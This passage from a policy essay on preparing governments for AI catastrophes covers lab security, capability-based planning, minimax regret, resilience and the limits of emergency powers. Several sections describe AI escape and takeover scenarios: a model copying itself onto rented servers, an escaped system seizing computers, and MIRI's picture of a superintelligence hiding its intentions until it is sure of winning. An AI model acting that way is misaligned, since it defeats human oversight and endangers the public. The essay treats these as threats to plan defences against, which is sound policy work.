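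The closest published figure for Anthropic is a staffing estimate in its 2025 policy, where the company expected ASL-3 to require 5–10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In a company of 2,000 people, that would be 100 to 200. RAND's strongest class of attacker has about 1,000 people working on one operation. The comparison is crude, because a good defense can stop any number of attackers and the company also benefits from security work at its suppliers. But it shows why a company might struggle to defend itself against such an attacker on its own.

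Security staffing rose at first. Jeffrey recalls that Anthropic's security team was two people working part-time in 2022, and says it had grown to a few dozen by early 2024. That is a large improvement, though the company would have needed much of it just to deal with ordinary criminals as it grew.

The CyberScoop article argues that the money is going to the wrong part of the problem. AI companies have started programmes that use their models to find software flaws and write patches, partly because they depend on the same software. But somebody has to install the patches in power stations and water systems, which are fragile, short of staff and unable to stop for repairs. The researchers think the government should lead that work, but it has cut the resources of CISA, the agency responsible for much of America's civilian cyber defence.

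This argument about incentives is plausible, but it includes no spending figures for either side. Companies will tend to fund the defences they know how to build, and an opponent can wait for a patch, study what it fixes, and attack systems that don't have it yet.

AI companies could report roughly how much they spend defending against each of RAND's five classes of attacker, with a separate figure for measures that protect against more than one class. Publishing a detailed breakdown would show attackers where the defences were weak, so companies might have to give the full version only to a regulator or an outside auditor. The regulator or auditor could still notice if a company had spent nothing on defending against an attacker it said it feared.

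## Choosing protection that does not depend on predicting the catastrophe

Emergency and defence planners use capability-based planning to prepare without knowing who will attack or what will go wrong. They list the things a government could do in a crisis, check each one against every scenario in a set, and fund those that would help in many scenarios or have no substitute. They still need scenarios, but a wrong guess about which one will happen does less damage.

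### Rating each response capability

Mengesha and colleagues have tried this for AI. They describe each response capability as an action plus something to act on, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each scenario, they ask five questions:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it change the outcome?
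5. How much harm would using it do?

The first three answers are yes or no, and the last two are scores from 1 to 3.

In the scenario where the AI model copies itself onto rented computers, one useful capability would be ordering cloud companies to shut down machines. A planner might decide that the need is clear, that a government without the legal power could not improvise it in time, and that the response would fail if a cloud company refused to cooperate. The order scores 3 for effectiveness because it could end the crisis, and 2 for harm because innocent customers would lose their services.

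The planner can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The table shows the five rules from the pilot study and the result of applying each to this invented example.

| Rule | When a capability counts | Does the shutdown order count? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm. | Yes |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm. | Yes |
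| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort. | No |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly, and the response fails without it. | Yes |
| Worst case | It has no substitute in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival. | Only if the escape is that serious |

Under each rule, the capabilities that count in the most scenarios rank highest. A new minister who is more cautious than the last can switch rules without repeating the ratings.

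### What the pilot found

Mobilising institutions and working jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except "decisive only". Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use ranked highest, counting in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions counted in only 4 percent. Coordination therefore seems to help in most crises but rarely to end them.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the ranking holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed how much risk to accept. But some of the agreement between the rules is built in. Any capability that passes "decisive only" or "do no harm" must also pass "no regret", and any that passes "worst case" must also pass "no substitute". "Mobilise institutions" is also so general that almost any crisis would call for it.

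The most striking result is still that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes. Suppose each of the 12 works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they all work is

0.9¹² = 28 percent.

At 99 percent each, the chance that all 12 capabilities work rises to 89 percent. If the researchers are right, spreading money thinly over all 12 might achieve very little. The biological scenarios had few such capabilities, so each improvement would help on its own. Real responses are probably less fragile than this calculation implies, since even a slow, partial shutdown might keep some hospitals running.

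Loss of control also had the largest gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise, at 62 percent. The gap was 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyber attacks. The scenarios that threatened human survival added only four capabilities to those already useful in lesser global catastrophes: containing computing power, AI models, AI systems in use, and infrastructure. Protecting against the worst cases may therefore take only a few extra capabilities, though they may not be cheap.

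The evidence for all this is very thin. The researchers made the ratings themselves, for only 13 of 65 capabilities and at most twice each, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. A full study would need several raters for each of the 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. The researchers also rated an imaginary, generally competent government, whereas a real country with few data centres can't shut down a model that runs abroad, however good its laws are.

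Nobody has yet checked the method against a real crisis. Researchers could give raters only the information officials had in 2019 and see whether the raters list mass contact tracing, which Britain turned out to lack. Until someone does this, the pilot shows that a small team can carry out the method, but not that its rankings are right.

Some of the advice takes few enough resources to follow anyway. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and to check which contacts they already have with AI labs, cloud companies and foreign regulators. They cite Chatham House's finding that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand.

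Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave similar advice to the US government in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, after working through only three scenarios. In one, employees at an AI company fear that their new system is dangerous but don't know whom in government to tell. The paper recommends a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with AI developers, emergency drills and a clearer division of responsibilities. The similarity is only weak support for the pilot, because the pilot drew on the paper when compiling its own list. But a hotline would be useful whether the caller had noticed a spy, a reckless manager or a deceptive model.

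### Robust decisions and minimax regret

The pilot applies principles from robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s. Planners test a proposed plan in many futures, often with a computer model. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change it to do better there, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one.

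Minimax regret is one way to compare plans without probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. Planners find each plan's largest regret and choose the plan for which it is smallest. (Mengesha and colleagues call their "no substitute" rule "minimax", but it is a different calculation.)

Suppose a government can afford either a narrow detector that spots known ways criminals misuse AI, or broad powers to shut down AI systems and switch essential services to backups. The table gives invented losses, with regret in brackets.

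| Plan | Criminal misuse | State attack | Unlisted event | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow detector | 2 (0) | 9 (4) | 10 (4) | 4 |
| Broad shutdown and backup powers | 4 (2) | 5 (0) | 6 (0) | 2 |

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the broad powers. They do worse against criminals, but by at most 2, while the detector can do worse by 4.

A planner who prefers to use probabilities can compare expected losses. If criminal misuse has probability *p*, the detector saves 2 with probability *p* and costs an extra 4 the rest of the time. It is better on average only if

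2*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3.

The planner only has to decide whether criminal misuse is more than twice as likely as the other two futures combined, which is much easier than estimating how likely an unimagined catastrophe is.

The column for the unlisted event is the weak point, because somebody had to guess that backups would help against a disaster whose mechanism nobody knows. That guess is reasonable if the disaster cuts off power or payments, but not if it spreads through the backups.

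Minimax regret can also give odd results when planners add an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a compensation fund would reduce the loss from criminal misuse to 0 but leave a loss of 12 in the other two futures. In the criminal misuse future, regret then rises to 2 for the detector and 4 for the broad powers. The two options now tie, each with a largest regret of 4, although their losses have not changed. It seems sensible to use minimax regret alongside expected loss, and to examine the options more closely when the two rules rank them differently.

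### Preparing for consequences that many disasters share

Governments already use a simpler version of this idea. The UK government prepares for common consequences, such as disruption to essential services, "regardless of their cause". It encourages companies that run infrastructure to check whether their emergency plans would still work if, for example, power and water failed together.

The cause of a technology failure may not matter at first to the people affected. NDTV's *Cyber Outages*, an opinion column, describes a run of failures in November 2026 in which bank customers in the United States couldn't reach their money, operations in England were postponed, and more than 9,000 flights were cancelled. The companies blamed software bugs, and a contractor's faulty router stopped the flights. But someone locked out of a bank account would need cash just the same if a foreign state or an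 AI system were responsible. According to the column, Britain asks households to keep three days' food, water and cash, Germany recommends ten days' supplies, and Sweden's central bank wants people to keep a week's cash at home.

Preparations like these have to last as long as the disruption. Engineers can usually fix a bug within days, but a hostile state could wait until hospitals have used up their generator fuel and then attack the grid again. It could also attack the backup itself, for example by targeting a supplier that most of a region's hospitals buy their fuel from. Planners who prepare for shared consequences therefore need to ask how long the backup would last and what it depends on.

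Backups also cost money every year, even when nothing happens. Prospect's *Resilience isn’t an absolute… and six other lessons*, based on discussions with British infrastructure experts, reports that most communications companies don't believe customers would pay an extra £15–20 a month for a near-perfect network. A government that wants more protection than customers will buy has to pay for it or require it by law.

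It may be easier to act now than later. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is coming to depend on AI, which leaves people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this to how utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. AI helps to manage the power grid, and the data centres that run AI need power from it. An order to shut down AI systems that would only be inconvenient today could cause a blackout in a few years if power companies no longer have staff who can run the grid without AI.

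### Triggers agreed in advance

Some protection is worth having in almost any future. Sarma and colleagues list government expertise in AI, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international cooperation. Most of these would help a government notice a danger but not stop it, so they work best alongside the powers that Mengesha and colleagues consider.

Other measures make sense only if AI advances quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that preparing too much also has drawbacks. Rules written too early can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can hinder people who use AI for defence. A government can avoid paying for everything now by agreeing on what would trigger a review of its plans.

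The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, though the government has to build the payment system before those losses happen.

Sarma and colleagues caution against treating triggers as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result caused a dramatic change in policy. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is a good argument against automatic shutdowns, but a weaker one against automatic reviews. A review does little harm if the alarm is false, and without a fixed rule officials can always find a reason to wait.

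A trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose a national shutdown system takes two years to build, and the length of the projects that AI can complete alone doubles every six months. That length will double four times during construction, growing 16-fold. To have the system ready by the time AI can complete 16-week projects, the government has to start building it when AI can complete one-week projects. The multi-week software projects that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger might therefore come too late for anything that takes years to build.

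Since a hostile actor may hide the sign, a review every six months, whether or not anything has happened, would provide some extra protection.

### Can society recover from its mistakes?

People who take advanced AI seriously disagree about how much any of these preparations could achieve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making models safe or keeping them away from dangerous people. They accept that slowing AI down can gain useful time. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which would limit how quickly AI transforms society.

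An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), gives examples of this delay. Organisations have been slow to adopt complex AI where mistakes are dangerous, partly because it is hard to test for every situation. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. If AI spreads this slowly, institutions have time to learn from such failures. But Pendleton and colleagues, who also want more resilience, see AI spreading through infrastructure at "breakneck speed". If they are right, resilience is more urgent and institutions have less time to build it.

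Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe resilience as the ability to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, and put it into effect. This cycle works well if society can go through it several times. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, doubt that society still can. They argue that people find destructive uses for a technology more easily than constructive ones, and that institutions can no longer consistently absorb the shocks. Their examples include social media and industrially made junk food. These have been hard to manage, but they also show that a society can handle a technology badly for decades and still be able to correct its mistakes.

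The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group co-founded by Yudkowsky, thinks superintelligence would not leave that opportunity. In *The Problem*, MIRI asks readers to imagine, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and so do about 200 years' worth of thinking each week. Such a system could hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and it could try many plans at once and need only one to work. MIRI therefore wants an international ban on building superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it is safe. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments don't act aggressively soon.

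Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, makes the same argument about retries in Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction with Nate Soares*. Engineers normally improve a technology by watching it fail, but the most important failure of superintelligence could kill the people who would learn from it.

Critics reply that there may be several years in which AI systems are about as capable as people but can't yet take over. Researchers could use those systems to improve defences, and safety methods that work on them might keep working on slightly better ones. MIRI answers that an AI system that can't take over has every reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do once it could. This is a strong objection to relying on behaviour alone. It means that a successful test wouldn't prove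 that safety methods work on more capable systems, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

The disagreement affects what governments should fund. Suppose that with the broad powers from the earlier example, the loss is 5 in an ordinary crisis and 100 if a hostile superintelligence appears, because nothing helps once it exists. A worldwide halt always loses 12 in benefits but prevents the superintelligence. The halt has the lower expected loss if the chance of that disaster without a halt is above 7/95, or about 7 percent. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 0.7 percent.

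MIRI's estimate is above both thresholds. The experts' 3 percent from the 2022 extinction tournament is above only the lower one, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below both. People can therefore disagree about a halt because they disagree about how likely extinction is, or about how much worse it is than an ordinary crisis. The example also assumes that the halt works, which would require rival countries to keep to it.

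Minimax regret doesn't solve the problem. If planners can choose only between the detector and the broad powers, both do equally badly against the superintelligence, so that future doesn't affect the result. If they can also choose the halt, its advantage in that future is so large that planners using the rule would choose it even if they thought the disaster had a one in a billion chance. This is Pascal's mugging again, and requiring a minimum likelihood for each future considered would again prevent it.

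Still, the two sides agree on some practical steps. MIRI wants an "off switch", meaning tracking AI hardware, keeping advanced work in a limited number of monitored places, and deciding in advance who can order a shutdown and how. It says this would also help in smaller emergencies, such as AI systems that get stuck responding to one another and slow down the internet. MIRI warns that keeping infrastructure from depending on AI will become harder, as do Pendleton and colleagues. A planner who doubts that superintelligence is near could support both the off switch and keeping infrastructure independent of AI for the sake of ordinary resilience.

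### Which catastrophes allow recovery

Recovery requires survivors who are free to act, a way to stop whatever is causing the harm, and enough working equipment to rebuild. The table shows how these requirements apply to several kinds of event.

| Event | Is recovery possible? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout or payment failure | Yes, though people may die while services are down. | Backups and repair teams |
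| Pandemic | Usually, for society as a whole | Early detection, treatment and ways to slow the spread |
| Theft of an AI model | The company can recover, but nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. | Security before the theft |
| Escaped AI system that defenders can still beat | Yes, if they find and stop the copies in time. | Fast detection and shutdown |
| Permanent takeover by a small group or an AI system | Perhaps not, because whoever is in control can block any correction. | Prevention |
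| Human extinction | No | Prevention |

An event can move down the table while officials are responding to it. An escaped model that engineers could stop on Monday might control its own computers by Friday. Wasil and colleagues similarly warn that a stolen model could leave the government much less able to respond to whatever happens next. Response plans should therefore cover when recovery would become impossible, as well as how much damage the crisis does each day.

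Resilience may also make the worst outcomes less likely. An AI system that needs to cut off a country's communications before it can take over will find this harder if the country has good backups. The backups might only delay defeat by the opponent that MIRI describes, but they might be enough to stop a weaker one.

### The dangers of broad emergency powers

A government power broad enough to counter many threats can also be used for other purposes. According to the essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 because the company would not drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the decision stood, companies such as Amazon and Google would have to keep Anthropic's models out of their work for the department. The essay accepts that the department could refuse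 to buy from Anthropic, but objects to the threat to the company's whole business. Whichever side was right, the government was using a security power to get its way in a dispute over how it could use AI.

Emergency powers can also harm people in other countries. Social Europe's *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* describes how a US order restricting some of Anthropic's models, over alleged security concerns, suddenly cut off European users. Mengesha and colleagues would count harm as severe if it fell on people who faced little of the original danger, or if it lasted for years after the government stopped using the power. Their "no regret" rule excludes a capability in any scenario where it would do severe harm, but the raters have to imagine the misuse first. The raters could easily miss it, because their instructions for judging when to use a capability assume a government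 acting in good faith.

Planners can correct this by including misuse as a separate future. The next table adds it to the invented example, along with a third plan that limits the powers. Regrets are again in brackets.

| Plan | Criminal misuse | State attack | Unlisted event | Government misuses its powers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow detector | 2 (0) | 9 (4) | 10 (4) | 1 (0) | 4 |
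| Broad powers | 4 (2) | 5 (0) | 6 (0) | 7 (6) | 6 |
| Limited powers | 4 (2) | 6 (1) | 7 (1) | 3 (2) | 2 |

The broad powers now have the largest regret, and the limited powers have the smallest. The limits make the response slightly slower or weaker in a real attack, but they prevent much of the harm from misuse.

An order to shut down AI systems could expire after 72 hours unless a court renewed it. It could apply to named systems instead of whole data centres, with hospitals and emergency services exempt until they had switched to backups. The official who gives the order should not also decide whether the emergency continues. Automatic expiry could be dangerous if an AI system only had to wait for it, so the court would need to be able to sit at short notice without the networks that the order had shut down.
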